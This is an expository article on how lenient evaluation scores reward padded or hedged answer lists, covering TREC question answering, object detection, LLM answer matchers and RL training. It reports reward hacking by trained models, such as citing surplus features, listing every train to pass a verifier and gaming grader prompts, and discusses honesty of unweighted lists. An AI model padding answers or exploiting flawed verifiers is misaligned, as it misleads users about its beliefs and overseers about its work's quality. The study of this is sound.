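Adjusted reciprocal rank equals the ordinary version whenever the question has an answer, because only the first correct item counts. For normalized DCG, the credit for each place shrinks so slowly that moving the terminal document down lowers the score by less than even E adds. On a single-answer question, adjusted average precision is the mean of reciprocal rank and F1, so its best length lies between theirs. Under all four measures, a list with no correct items scores 0 at any length, so a system gets no credit for shortening it.

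The change matters most for questions without an answer. For these, an empty list has an adjusted reciprocal rank of 1, a list with one wrong answer has 1/2, and a list with two has 1/3. Liu and colleagues tested the change on systems from the 2001 question-answering track of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Of the track's 492 questions, 49 had no answer in the document collection. Systems could return up to five ranked items per question, and one of them could be "NIL", meaning no answer exists.

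Systems could therefore use NIL as a hedge, and two put it in fifth place on every list. This earned them a reciprocal rank of at least 1/5 on each of the 49 questions, which is worth about 0.02 on the average over all questions. They gave up only what another answer in fifth place would have earned.

The adjusted scores ranked the 47 available systems in nearly the same order as the original scores. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.96 for reciprocal rank and 0.87 for average precision. This is weak evidence that the adjustment makes little difference, because the designers built those systems for a score that gave no credit for short lists. Even after Liu and colleagues cut the lists off at NIL, about 16,000 of the 23,124 replies filled all five places.

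*Ranking Interruptus* (Mizzaro, 2022), a later study of lists that stop early, reached a similar conclusion about the standard scores. Only Observational Information Effectiveness, a score based on Shannon's information theory, satisfied all the desired properties for such lists. In experiments on nine TREC datasets, the most suitable scores were this one and a version of RBP that subtracts for the effort of reading irrelevant documents.

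### From five answers to one at TREC

The organisers of the question-answering track chose a simpler approach. In its first three years, 1999 to 2001, a system returned up to five short passages per question and scored the reciprocal rank of the first that contained a correct answer. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, gives the example of a question about which US river people call the Big Muddy, for which the assessors had to accept "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico". That string is itself a list of answers, so a system could hedge within each of its five passages as well as across them.

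In 2002 the track required one response per question, and the response had to be exact. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track* adds that a separate task for lists had the same requirement, so each string had to be "nothing more or less than an answer". In the main task, systems also had to sort the 500 questions from the one they were most confident about to the one they were least confident about. The confidence-weighted score for $N$ questions was

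$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{number correct among the first } i}{i}.$$

Suppose a system gets two of four questions right. It scores $(1+1+2/3+1/2)/4$, or 0.79, if it ranks those two first, and $(0+0+1/3+1/2)/4$, or 0.21, if it ranks them last. In the results, a system that answered 54.2% of the questions correctly finished ahead of one that answered 58.0% correctly, because it was better at ranking its correct answers first.

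Voorhees checked whether the new task still ranked systems reliably. Three assessors judged every response, and they disagreed on about half of the responses that at least one of them had not marked wrong. A third of the disagreements were about whether an answer was exact, for example whether "Kidman" was enough to identify Tom Cruise's wife, Nicole Kidman. Rankings based on one assessor's judgements had an average correlation of 0.93 with the official ranking, down from 0.967 in 2001. Voorhees considered this good enough, and some drop is expected because one response carries less information than five.

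The new score removed the reward for a second candidate but still gave systems a reason to reveal some of their doubt, by ordering the questions according to their confidence. A system whose confidence in its answers to two questions is 0.9 and 0.8 submits the same order as one whose confidence is 0.3 and 0.2. Neither system can report that a second candidate for a question was nearly as likely as the first.

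### Hedged predictions in object detection

Researchers in instance segmentation kept a score that wrong items at the end of the list don't lower. Their programs outline every object they find in a photograph and give each outline a category and a confidence. The standard score is again average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall when all the predictions for a category are sorted by confidence.

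Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond mAP*, give an example in which a program makes ten predictions for ten objects and one prediction is wrong. If the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, average precision is 0.81. If it has the lowest, average precision is 0.90, the same as without it. A program can therefore add doubtful predictions below its good ones without lowering its score, and any that are right raise it.

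Jena and colleagues found two forms of this. In spatial hedging, a program outlines the same object several times with slightly different borders. In category hedging, it gives one outline several labels, such as both "car" and "truck". When they compared two versions of the step that removes duplicates, the more lenient one kept five more correct predictions and 286 more wrong ones than the stricter one, and the wrong ones did not lower average precision. DETR is another program that outlines objects. DETR's developers reported a gain of two points from replacing every "background" label with the program's second choice of category, which made it report 100 objects in every photograph.

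Here are the results for six programs built on the same underlying network and tested on COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The last column counts the predictions per real object that cover it but have the wrong label:

| Program | Average precision | F1 | Wrong labels per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| QueryInst | 41.0 | 19.9 | 2.64 |
| HTC | 39.6 | 26.4 | 1.98 |
| SOLOv2 | 39.0 | 21.6 | 1.05 |
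| Mask R-CNN | 38.6 | 41.7 | 0.56 |
| CondInst | 38.5 | 33.5 | 1.17 |
| Jena and colleagues' program | 37.4 | 45.9 | 0.57 |

The order by F1 is close to the reverse of the order by average precision. The last program is a version of SOLOv2 with a filter that discards an outline if a separate map of the picture doesn't support its category. The filter more than doubled F1 and lowered average precision by 1.6 points, which Jena and colleagues call a slight drop. But that is about the size of the gaps between the leading programs, so a developer competing on average precision would lose places by using the filter.

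Jena and colleagues describe the hedging as an unintended result of design choices that raised the score. It still counts as padding, at least where developers kept a choice because it raised the score.

Average precision is easier to defend here than for a plain answer list, because every prediction comes with a confidence. A user can discard predictions below some threshold, much as a reader can stop partway down a ranking. But the score doesn't help in choosing the threshold, since it never improves when a program discards predictions. It also depends only on the order of the confidences, so a program could halve every one of them without changing its average precision. A user who kept only predictions above 0.5 would then see none.

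## Whether graders are fooled and whether training produces padding

A lenient score leads to padded answers only if the grader gives credit for padded replies and something, usually training, makes such replies more common. Either can happen without the other. For example, a grader might pass every list while the systems it grades keep giving one answer.

### What a substring matcher accepts

Substring matching is the usual way to program a containment check. The program converts the reply and the reference answer to lower case, strips the punctuation, and searches the reply for the reference as an unbroken run of characters. If the search succeeds, the reply passes, whatever else it contains. If the reference is "Canberra", the reply "The capital is Sydney, not Canberra" passes, although it rejects the right answer.

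Padding therefore always works on this grader, and we don't need an experiment to confirm it. Substring matching also rejects correct answers, such as "ninety-four" when the reference is "1994". Many benchmarks therefore give a language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and use it to judge whether the two answers agree. Such a model could detect that a reply names two cities, but it might not penalize the reply for that.

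### Language models as matchers

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tried to raise scores with three kinds of manipulated reply:

- For a verbose reply, the prompt asked for 10 to 15 sentences instead of three or four.
- For a "forward" reply, the model saw the multiple-choice options. It put the option it considered most correct near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, and presented both as valid.
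- For a "strategic" reply, the prompt told the model to consider including several answers if it was unsure, and to stay vague enough to game the grader.

GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the replies to questions from two difficult exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B then each acted as a matcher, grading the replies both as right or wrong and on a continuous scale from 0 to 1.

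Khatore and colleagues report that the ordinary replies scored higher than the manipulated ones in every experiment except those with Gemma on GPQA. But in their table for the strategic replies on GPQA, the manipulated replies have the higher average in 12 of 32 comparisons, and eight of those involve matchers other than Gemma. The differences are small, at most 0.3 standard deviations, so the table gives little sign that the strategy raises scores, but it also doesn't support the claim that the strategy nearly always lowers them.

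They also report an attack success rate, the share of questions on which the manipulated reply scored higher than the ordinary one. For strategic replies on GPQA, it was at most 9.4% under right-or-wrong grading (10 of 106 questions) and up to 48.9% under continuous grading (45 of 92). Part of this gap comes from the definition, because a reply has to go from failing to passing under right-or-wrong grading, while a rise from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough on the continuous scale. The rate also ignores questions on which the manipulation lowered the score. In the 48.9% case, the average rose by only 0.06 standard deviations, so lower scores on other questions cancelled most of the gains.

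A low attack success rate can come from a grader that is too lenient. If a matcher passes nearly every ordinary reply, few failures are left for an attack to turn into passes. With Gemma as the right-or-wrong matcher and GPT-4.1 mini as the writer, the rate was 2.8% on one half of GPQA and zero on the other. But Gemma also gave far higher scores than the other matchers and sometimes passed every reply in a set.

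The experiment's main weakness is that the strategic replies may not have been lists. The paper's sample question is how the wavelengths emitted by doubly ionised lithium compare with those of hydrogen. The ordinary reply is that they are one ninth as long. The strategic reply is that they are shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number, with no second candidate. This reply is vague rather than padded, and a strict matcher could fail it just for never stating the answer. The prompt also told the model that it did not need to be accurate, so some strategic replies may have lacked a correct answer that the ordinary version contained.

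The forward replies are closer to real padding, and they scored lower overall. But they explicitly presented two contradictory answers as both valid, which is easier to reject than "Canberra or Sydney". The prompts were also all fixed in advance, whereas a model in training could generate thousands of wordings and be rewarded for the ones that passed.

Padding raises the score if the matcher passes a large enough share of the padded replies that contain the correct answer. In the five-answer example, any share above 40% is enough. A researcher could measure this share by adding wrong candidates to correct replies, changing nothing else, and counting how many the matcher passes. The attack success rate doesn't measure it, because that rate is based on comparing replies that differ in many other ways.

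### A rule for replies that don't commit

A benchmark can also specify how the matcher should treat lists. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the SimpleQA questions and rewrote the grading instructions. They ran the existing grader on each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies on which its verdicts varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the patterns it graded inconsistently.

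Under the new instructions, a reply may mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, and the grader marks that one as correct or incorrect. If the reply never commits, it counts as not attempted. In one example from the instructions, a reply gets no credit because it gives three possible pairs of names for Obama's daughters, including the right pair, and says it isn't sure which is correct. Haas and colleagues say the rule is meant to remove any benefit from listing guesses.

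Their score shows how much a list gives up. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and one over attempted questions. With $N$ questions, $a$ attempts and $c$ correct answers, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{N+a}.$$

One more attempt adds 2 to the numerator if it is correct and 1 to the denominator either way. Committing to an answer therefore raises the expected score when its probability exceeds about $F/2$, the same threshold as for pooled F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 0.556, so its threshold is 0.278. A system at that level with the five-answer belief should commit to A, at 0.40. If all five answers had a probability of 0.20, it should not commit to any of them, and listing them would score no better than writing "I don't know".

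The rule depends on the matcher applying it correctly, and the grade still depends on the answer's wording. These instructions also mark "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" as incorrect, but count an uncommitted list joined by "or" as not attempted. "Canberra or Sydney" should therefore score slightly better than "Canberra and Sydney", since an unattempted answer, unlike an incorrect one, does not add to $a$.

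In the results table, the "Hedged" figure for every model equals 100% minus the share of questions attempted. It is 64.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure includes plain refusals and leaves out lists that end by committing to one answer, so it doesn't measure how often models list several answers.

### A taste for confident wording

Some graders compare two replies instead of marking each one alone, and a hedge can then affect the result even when both replies are right. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, built a test called PolyJudge-Uncertain from 320 short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer is written both plainly and with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably".

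The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 99.84% of the correct plain answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones when it marked answers one at a time. When it compared a correct plain answer with a correct hedged one, it chose the plain one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties. But it chose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one in only two of 1,280 pairs.

In an earlier pilot with 80 items, the judge also seemed to penalise hedging when it marked answers one at a time, accepting 95% of correct plain answers but only 60% of hedged ones. The gap disappeared after Datta and Baitalik fixed awkward sentences, particularly in Hindi. Tests of padding also require artificial replies, so awkward wording could distort their results too.

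The experiment used one judge and contained no answer lists, so it doesn't show how a judge would compare "Canberra" with "Canberra or Sydney". It does suggest that training on such comparisons would remove "probably" from correct answers, even though the word gives readers information.

### Signs of padding in trained models

Several teams noticed extra output after training on a lenient score, usually while working on something else. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents using a language model in place of a search engine. In preliminary experiments with a reward they call exact match, the agents often wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. The team then switched to F1 over words. Their first reward was probably closer to a containment check, because exact match as they define it for evaluation gives a long answer zero.

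*R1-Searcher* (2025) compared all three rewards and supports this reading. With the containment reward, the model often wrote long replies that included the correct answer among irrelevant material, while exact match made replies shorter. However, F1 produced the longest replies, so length alone is weak evidence of padding. Neither paper counts candidate answers, and the extra text may have been explanation.

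The pattern is easier to see when the output is a list. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. Their score groups words with similar meanings, so synonyms cost nothing and every new word is another chance to match the reference. After training on this score, the model produced long lists of emotion words. Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the list was longer than the reference list. For $m$ listed words and $r$ reference words, they tried

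$$\frac{1}{m-r+1}, \qquad \frac{r}{m} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\log r}{\log m}.$$

When the reference has three words and the answer lists six, the penalties multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three eliminated the overlong lists, and the test score fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The extra words had added less than a point, but training had still produced them. The logarithmic penalty is meant to be the mildest, but when the reference has only one word, it reduces the reward for any longer list to zero, because $\log 1 = 0$.

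*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports a larger effect in a model trained to choose software tools for chemistry questions. The average question needs 3.15 tool calls, and the model may make up to 16. When the reward was recall alone, the model learned to call everything, and the F1 of its choices was 32.82 out of 100. When the reward also included precision, F1 was 95.38 and the average number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the correct average. A model that makes all 16 calls, including the three or so it needs, would have an F1 of about 33, so the recall-trained model probably used nearly its whole allowance. Tool calls aren't candidate answers, but recall doesn't penalize extra ones in either case.

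Rewarding recall had a similar effect in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which trained a model to criticise other models' replies. The reward was the share of human criticisms that the model also made. The model learned to write too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose. Switching to a reward based on F1 didn't solve the problem permanently. Later in training, the model began to repeat the same criticism, apparently because the grader counted every copy as a match. The team then told the grader to check for repetition first.

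*Eat Your Precision* (2026) finds the same weakness in rubrics, which give points for each desired element in a reply. A reply can earn most of the points and still be full of poor material. The paper proposes splitting the reply into units and combining the rubric score with the share of units that are both necessary and factually correct. This depends on a judge recognising which units are necessary, and that is harder than counting cities.

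### Measuring the damage exactly

These reports don't show how much training on a lenient score lowers the quality of answers, because the researchers had no exact measure of quality to compare with the reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute the quality of every reply.

In this task, access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the kind of data involved. A model sees the rules, the situation and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. The features it cites form its answer list. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can check which features were responsible in each case.

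Suppose a message has ten features, and a rule blocks any message that sends passwords to a public website. Those two features together are enough to block it, whatever the other eight are, but neither is enough alone. An explanation that cites just those two has precision 1 and recall 1. One that cites all ten has recall 1 but precision 0.2, so its F1 is 1/3. True quality in the experiment is this F1, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

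Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of faulty verifier (the program that turns a reply into a reward). Two of them can't detect padding. The recall-only verifier leaves out precision. The sufficiency verifier measures how far the cited features determine the decision when they are held fixed. A reply that cites every feature always satisfies it, because no feature is left free to change the outcome.

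### Auditing a verifier before training

Before training, they tested each verifier on artificial explanations for 60 situations. Some explanations cited exactly the right features, some cited half of the right features, some cited all ten features, and others were wrong in different ways. From these they computed the selection error, the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations whose true quality differs. A tie counts as half an error, and a coin flip has a selection error of 0.5.

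We can do the same with four replies to the question about Australia's capital, taking F1 over answers as the true quality:

| Reply | True quality | Hit rate | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canberra, Sydney | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Canberra and four other cities | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four replies make six pairs. The hit rate ties the first three replies with one another, which makes three tied pairs. Each tie counts as half an error, so the selection error is 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25. Exact match ties the last three replies and has the same selection error. But the hit rate scores the four replies 0.25 too high on average, while exact match scores them 0.25 too low. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it overrates replies and pessimistic if it underrates them. An optimistic verifier can reward bad replies that the model is able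 to produce, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds credit from good ones.

### What training did

The team started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it until its explanations had a true quality of 0.731. They then trained copies for 150 steps on different rewards. The exact verifier scored every reply as well, but affected training only in the control runs. The final quality figures come from 96 decisions under rules that the model had not seen in training. The feature counts are averages from the first and last 20 training steps:

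| Reward | Selection error before training | Final score on that reward | Final true quality | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, first run | 0 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Exact, second run | 0 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |

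The model scored a nearly perfect 0.974 on the recall-only reward, but the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.731 to 0.692. That drop is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. The gap between 0.692 and the control runs' average of 0.871 is much too large to be chance. The sufficiency reward lowered true quality more clearly, to 0.667, and a second run ended at 0.639.

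One late explanation from the sufficiency run cites eight features, of which three matter. It mentions the user's role, the lack of a login, earlier violations and several details of the email, and it receives a perfect reward of 1.00 although its true quality is 0.55. The average explanation in that run shrank from 65 to 57 words as the lists grew, so a developer who watched only the length of replies would have missed the padding.

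The last row shows why a high selection error doesn't always lead to padding. A verifier that checks only the decision doesn't measure the quality of the explanation, so its selection error is about 0.5. But nearly every reply stated the right decision and received full marks. The training method learns from differences in score between replies to the same prompt, and in 137 of the 150 steps there were none. The reward therefore gave the model almost no training signal, and the model's lists did not grow. An audit also has to check how often all the replies to a prompt receive the same score.

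One run used a language model, Claude Haiku, to read the explanations, and reached a true quality of 0.865, level with the control runs. In a later audit its selection error was 0.090, and it slightly underrated the replies. This fits the weak results of Khatore and colleagues' manipulations, but Haiku only identified which features an explanation cited, and the formula still penalized the surplus ones. The run doesn't show that a model that decided the credit itself would have penalized them.

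### What did not replicate

The team repeated the work with different software, two base models and several training settings. The sufficiency reward did worse than the exact reward in all ten new comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. In all ten, the model trained with the sufficiency reward also cited more features than its control. Under the same settings, the recall-only reward lowered true quality more than the sufficiency reward did, to 0.122 below the control, and the model cited 2.85 more features than the control.

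The sufficiency reward did less damage in the new runs, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, and none of them did. A formula fitted to the original runs, which predicted damage from selection error and the share of useful training steps, greatly overestimated the damage in the new ones. Optimistic verifiers still did more harm than pessimistic ones for the same selection error, but the estimated ratio is very uncertain, anywhere from 1 to 10.5 in the new runs.

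The model's starting ability mattered in one case. For Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, the damage was negligible at first, at 0.017, but rose to 0.087 when the researchers fine-tuned the model for longer before the main training. They conclude that a model has to be competent enough to exploit the reward. Beyond that point, damage did not rise steadily with competence, and they trained nothing larger than four billion parameters, so we can't extend the pattern to frontier models with any confidence.

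Training on nine real access policies, with another five kept for testing, had no measurable effect. The true reasons in these policies consist of only one or two features, and the untrained model already scored 0.759, so it had little to learn from most training steps. The model that had learned to pad on the artificial rules still padded when it explained real ones. Its recall was 0.965, and its precision of 0.702 was among the lowest in the comparison. Its F1 of 0.779 was the highest, though the differences in F1 are within the margin of error. Average F1, the only score given in most DeepSearchQA results, would not show that this model had learned to cite nearly everything.

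### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

Another training experiment shows that the verifier alone can cause a model to list items, though in this case every item is correct. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them. A good rule might be that trains with a red car go east. The verifier checks only whether the rule puts each train in the right group, so a model can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one.

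GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, sometimes took this shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, never did. There were 458 shortcuts in the upper half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the lower half. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and 84 at the highest. Some of GPT-5's lists were written as rules but had the names of individual cars hidden in them.

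Those models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the verifier. One copy was trained with the original check, and the other with a check that renames the trains first, so that a real rule still passes but a list of names fails. The first copy increasingly passed by listing names, while the second almost never did. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to exploit a flaw in its verifier. It isn't evidence of hedging, because the model was certain of every train it named.

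### Recall scoring without training

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *QO-BENCH*, looked for padding in systems that had not trained on the score. Their benchmark asks questions about company events reported in 22,984 news articles, such as which firms bought other firms in both 2012 and 2022. It grades by recall, so a system could score well on some questions by returning every firm it knows. They therefore compared the length of each answer list with the length of the reference list, over 735 questions:

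| System | Recall | Typical length relative to reference | More than twice as long | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the relevant articles | 52.2% | 0.67 | 1.2% | 17.1% |
| Model with one search | 25.2% | 0.50 | 4.9% | 32.7% |
| Model with repeated searches | 23.9% | 0.25 | 10.7% | 48.8% |
| Database built from the articles | 37.9% | 1.75 | 41.9% | 11.8% |

Most lists were too short. Two further systems, which search a graph of companies and events, returned nothing for 61% and 90% of the questions. Only the database regularly returned too many items, and padding is a poor explanation for this. The database holds about 5.6 times as many events as the reference set, and many of its surplus items are real. For one question it returned the company Trimble, which had announced and completed acquisitions in the relevant year but was missing from the reference set. The surplus items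 were not guesses, and the database would have returned the same list under a stricter score.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recall does not reward overlong lists, because the system with repeated searches had more overlong lists than the one with a single search, yet lower recall. But those two systems also differ in how they search. Adding answers to a list still can't lower any one system's recall, so the results show only that these systems did not take advantage of the reward for longer lists.

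If padding comes mainly from feedback, we should expect this contrast with the recall-trained model of Arunkumar and colleagues. The QO-Bench systems never had the chance to learn that longer lists scored higher, and the experiments on thresholds in prompts suggest that many models would not work this out from a description of the score. The starting points also differ. Before recall training, the explanations from Arunkumar and colleagues' model already cited about six features, usually more than they needed, so further items were mostly wrong. A system that returns half of the correct companies still has omissions to fix, so training it on recall might improve its lists for some time before it began to pad them.

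In DeepSearchQA, 10% to 21% of the replies that were otherwise complete included extra answers, which could come from either source. Gupta and colleagues tested finished products and had no access to the rewards used to train them. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to run the same agent before and after training on each reward and count both the correct and wrong items in its lists.

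## Whether an unweighted list can be an honest answer

A padded list can be literally true. A system that replies "Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth or Hobart" claims only that the capital is one of five cities, and it is. If the reply is dishonest, the fault must lie in what it leads a reader to believe about the system. The case against padding an unweighted list, one with neither probabilities nor a ranking, goes like this:

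1. A reader takes the list to name the answers that the system considers serious possibilities.
2. On a padded list, the score determines which answers appear, not the system's belief.
3. The reader therefore gets a false idea of what the system believes.
4. Giving readers a false idea of one's belief for the sake of a score is dishonest.

The argument holds only for some lists, because readers interpret lists in different ways and the score influences some lists more than others.

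### True, informative, calibrated and candid

People can easily defend a list by one standard when the complaint concerns another. A list joined by "or" is true if it contains the correct answer, and it is more informative the more other answers it rules out. Calibration applies to stated probabilities, and an unweighted list states none, so it can be well or badly calibrated only if readers know how often such lists are right. A reply is candid if it leaves the reader with roughly the probabilities the system assigns to the possible answers.

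A system that is 99% sure Australia's capital is Sydney and replies "Sydney" is candid and informative, but wrong. If a system strongly favours Canberra but lists five cities, its answer is certain to be right, but it isn't candid because it hides that preference. The argument against padding is about candour, so sincerely believing that the capital is one of the five doesn't excuse the list.

The philosopher Paul Grice's "Logic and Conversation" (1975) explains how a true reply can mislead. His maxim of quality tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. His maxim of quantity tells them to be as informative as the conversation requires. Hearers draw conclusions by assuming that speakers follow both. In one example, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France". The natural conclusion is that the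 speaker doesn't know the town. If the speaker does know it, the reply is true but misleading. "Canberra or Sydney" similarly suggests that a system can't decide between the two, which is misleading if it is 95% sure of Canberra.

Grice's maxims of quality and quantity conflict when a system is unsure. In the earlier example, the system gives answers A to E probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Quality counts against answering "A" without qualification, because the system thinks A is probably wrong, but listing all five answers rules out nothing, which counts against quantity. The maxims include no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

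### What a reader learns from a list

Quillien, Bramley and Lucas, in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, treat a guess as a compressed summary of the speaker's probabilities. In their model, the hearer assumes that every answer mentioned is some fixed number of times as likely as every answer left out, and makes no other distinction. A good guess is one that gives the hearer probabilities close to the speaker's. If the speaker's probabilities are $p_i$ and the hearer's are $q_i$, the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

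$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two agree.

Suppose the hearer takes listed answers to be four times as likely as unlisted ones. "A or B" then gives the hearer a probability of 0.36 for each of A and B and 0.09 for each of the others. The table gives the distance for each list, first for a system with the five-answer belief and then for one that has no idea and gives each answer 0.20:

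| List | Distance, five-answer belief | Distance, no idea |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| A–B | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| A–C | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| A–D | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| A–E | 0.22 | 0 |

For a system with the five-answer belief, the most candid list is "A or B", and the full list is the most misleading. For a system with no idea which answer is right, the full list is perfectly candid and every shorter list is misleading. A long list is therefore dishonest only if the system could have narrowed it down.

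The result also depends on how the reader interprets omissions. If the reader takes listed answers to be 20 times as likely as unlisted ones, the best list for the five-answer belief has four entries, and "A" alone is the most misleading reply, at 0.59. A reader who treats unlisted diagnoses as practically ruled out needs a longer list than one who treats the list as a few suggestions.

There is some evidence that people interpret lists this way. In one experiment, Quillien and colleagues asked participants to infer the contents of a box of coloured balls from another person's guess about which colour would come out. They report that their models accurately predict both how people make guesses and how they interpret them. Readers of AI output have much less information than these participants, who knew which colours were possible.

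### How much of the list the score determines

The score only partly determines a padded list. On a single-answer question, the system's beliefs determine which answers go on the list first, and the score determines only where the list ends.

Under F1, a reader who knows the stopping rule can conclude from "A or B" that the system assigns B more than half the probability it assigns A, but under the hit rate the same reader learns only which answers the system could generate.

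A convention doesn't mislead people who know about it. When an image program returns five labels for every photograph, its developers don't conclude that it has detected five objects. But a list that is honest towards a grader, who knows that the benchmark uses a hit rate, could mislead a member of the public who later uses the trained model and doesn't know which score shaped its replies. The habit of padding answers can outlast the benchmark. Arunkumar and colleagues' model, trained on artificial access policies, kept padding its explanations of real ones.

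### Systems without a stable belief

Another objection is that a language model may have no belief to misreport. It can give different answers when someone asks the same question twice, and its stated confidence is often far from its accuracy.

A system's answers can seem inconsistent even when its belief is stable. A system with the five-answer belief should reply "A" when asked which answer is correct, and "No" when asked whether A is correct, since A has a probability of only 0.40. People do this too. *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) argues that this pattern conflicts with the plausible demand that a person's guesses fit together, and that a familiar way of treating guesses as relative to context doesn't resolve the conflict.

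If a system has no stable belief, padding can't misreport one, but the list can still mislead. A reader who sees "A or B" will assume the system has narrowed the question down to two answers. If it would have listed C and D a minute later, that assumption is false, whether or not the score influenced the list.

Instability makes padding harder to establish, because the test for padding assumes the system's belief stays the same when the score changes. If merely describing a different score changes which answers the model treats as likely, a shorter list no longer shows that the missing entries were padding. A researcher could check for this by asking for single answers many times under each description, in several wordings, and comparing how often each answer comes up.

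### Trading the risk of error against information

Philosophers have tried to supply the exchange rate that Grice's maxims lack. Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), treated accepting a conclusion as a gamble in which a person risks error to gain information. As Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, give the formula, the expected value of a list $L$ on a question with $N$ possible answers is

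$$P(L) - q\,\frac{|L|}{N},$$

where $P(L)$ is the probability that the list contains the correct answer and $q$, between 0 and 1, is the speaker's boldness. Each entry costs $q/N$, so the speaker should list the answers whose probability is above that.

With five possible answers, the penalty for each entry is at most 0.20. The boldest speaker with the five-answer belief therefore lists A and B, and one with $q=0.6$ adds C. No value of $q$ makes "A" alone the best reply, because B's probability of 0.30 always exceeds the penalty for listing it. That seems too cautious, since naming only the favourite is an ordinary way to guess.

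Dorst and Mandelkern want a theory that allows an unweighted list as an honest answer. Their main example is Latif, who has to choose between four law schools. Based on past applicants, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for New York University. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both reasonable guesses, although "Yale" is probably wrong. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is a strange guess, even though it is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%). They argue that a good guess can be any length but never includes an answer while leaving out a more likely one. They criticise Levi's rule for not allowing "heads" as a guess about a fair coin, and blame ties in probability. But the problem isn't limited to ties, because their own version of the formula never recommends "Yale" alone either, and no two of the schools are tied.

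Their alternative gives a false guess no value and a true one more value the more answers it rules out:

$$V(L) = P(L)\,J^{(N-|L|)/N}.$$

The exponent is the share of possible answers that the list excludes, and $J$, which is at least 1, measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. For the five-answer belief the values are:

| $J$ | A | A–B | A–C | A–D | A–E | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
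| 2 | 0.70 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 2.14 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 100 | 15.92 | 11.09 | 5.36 | 2.39 | 1.00 | 1 |

Answering "A" alone is best when $J$ is above 16.4, and giving the full list is best when $J$ is below 1.29. At $J=1$ the formula equals the probability of a hit. A system that pads its list when scored by hit rate is therefore acting like a speaker who cares about being right but not about being informative.

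This makes it hard to criticize a list for its length. Dorst and Mandelkern allow any value of $J$ from 1 upwards. They suggest that people in conversation signal the value with phrases such as "Yale, surely" or "I'd guess Yale, but it's hard to say". An unweighted list has no such signal, so a reader can't work out which value produced it.

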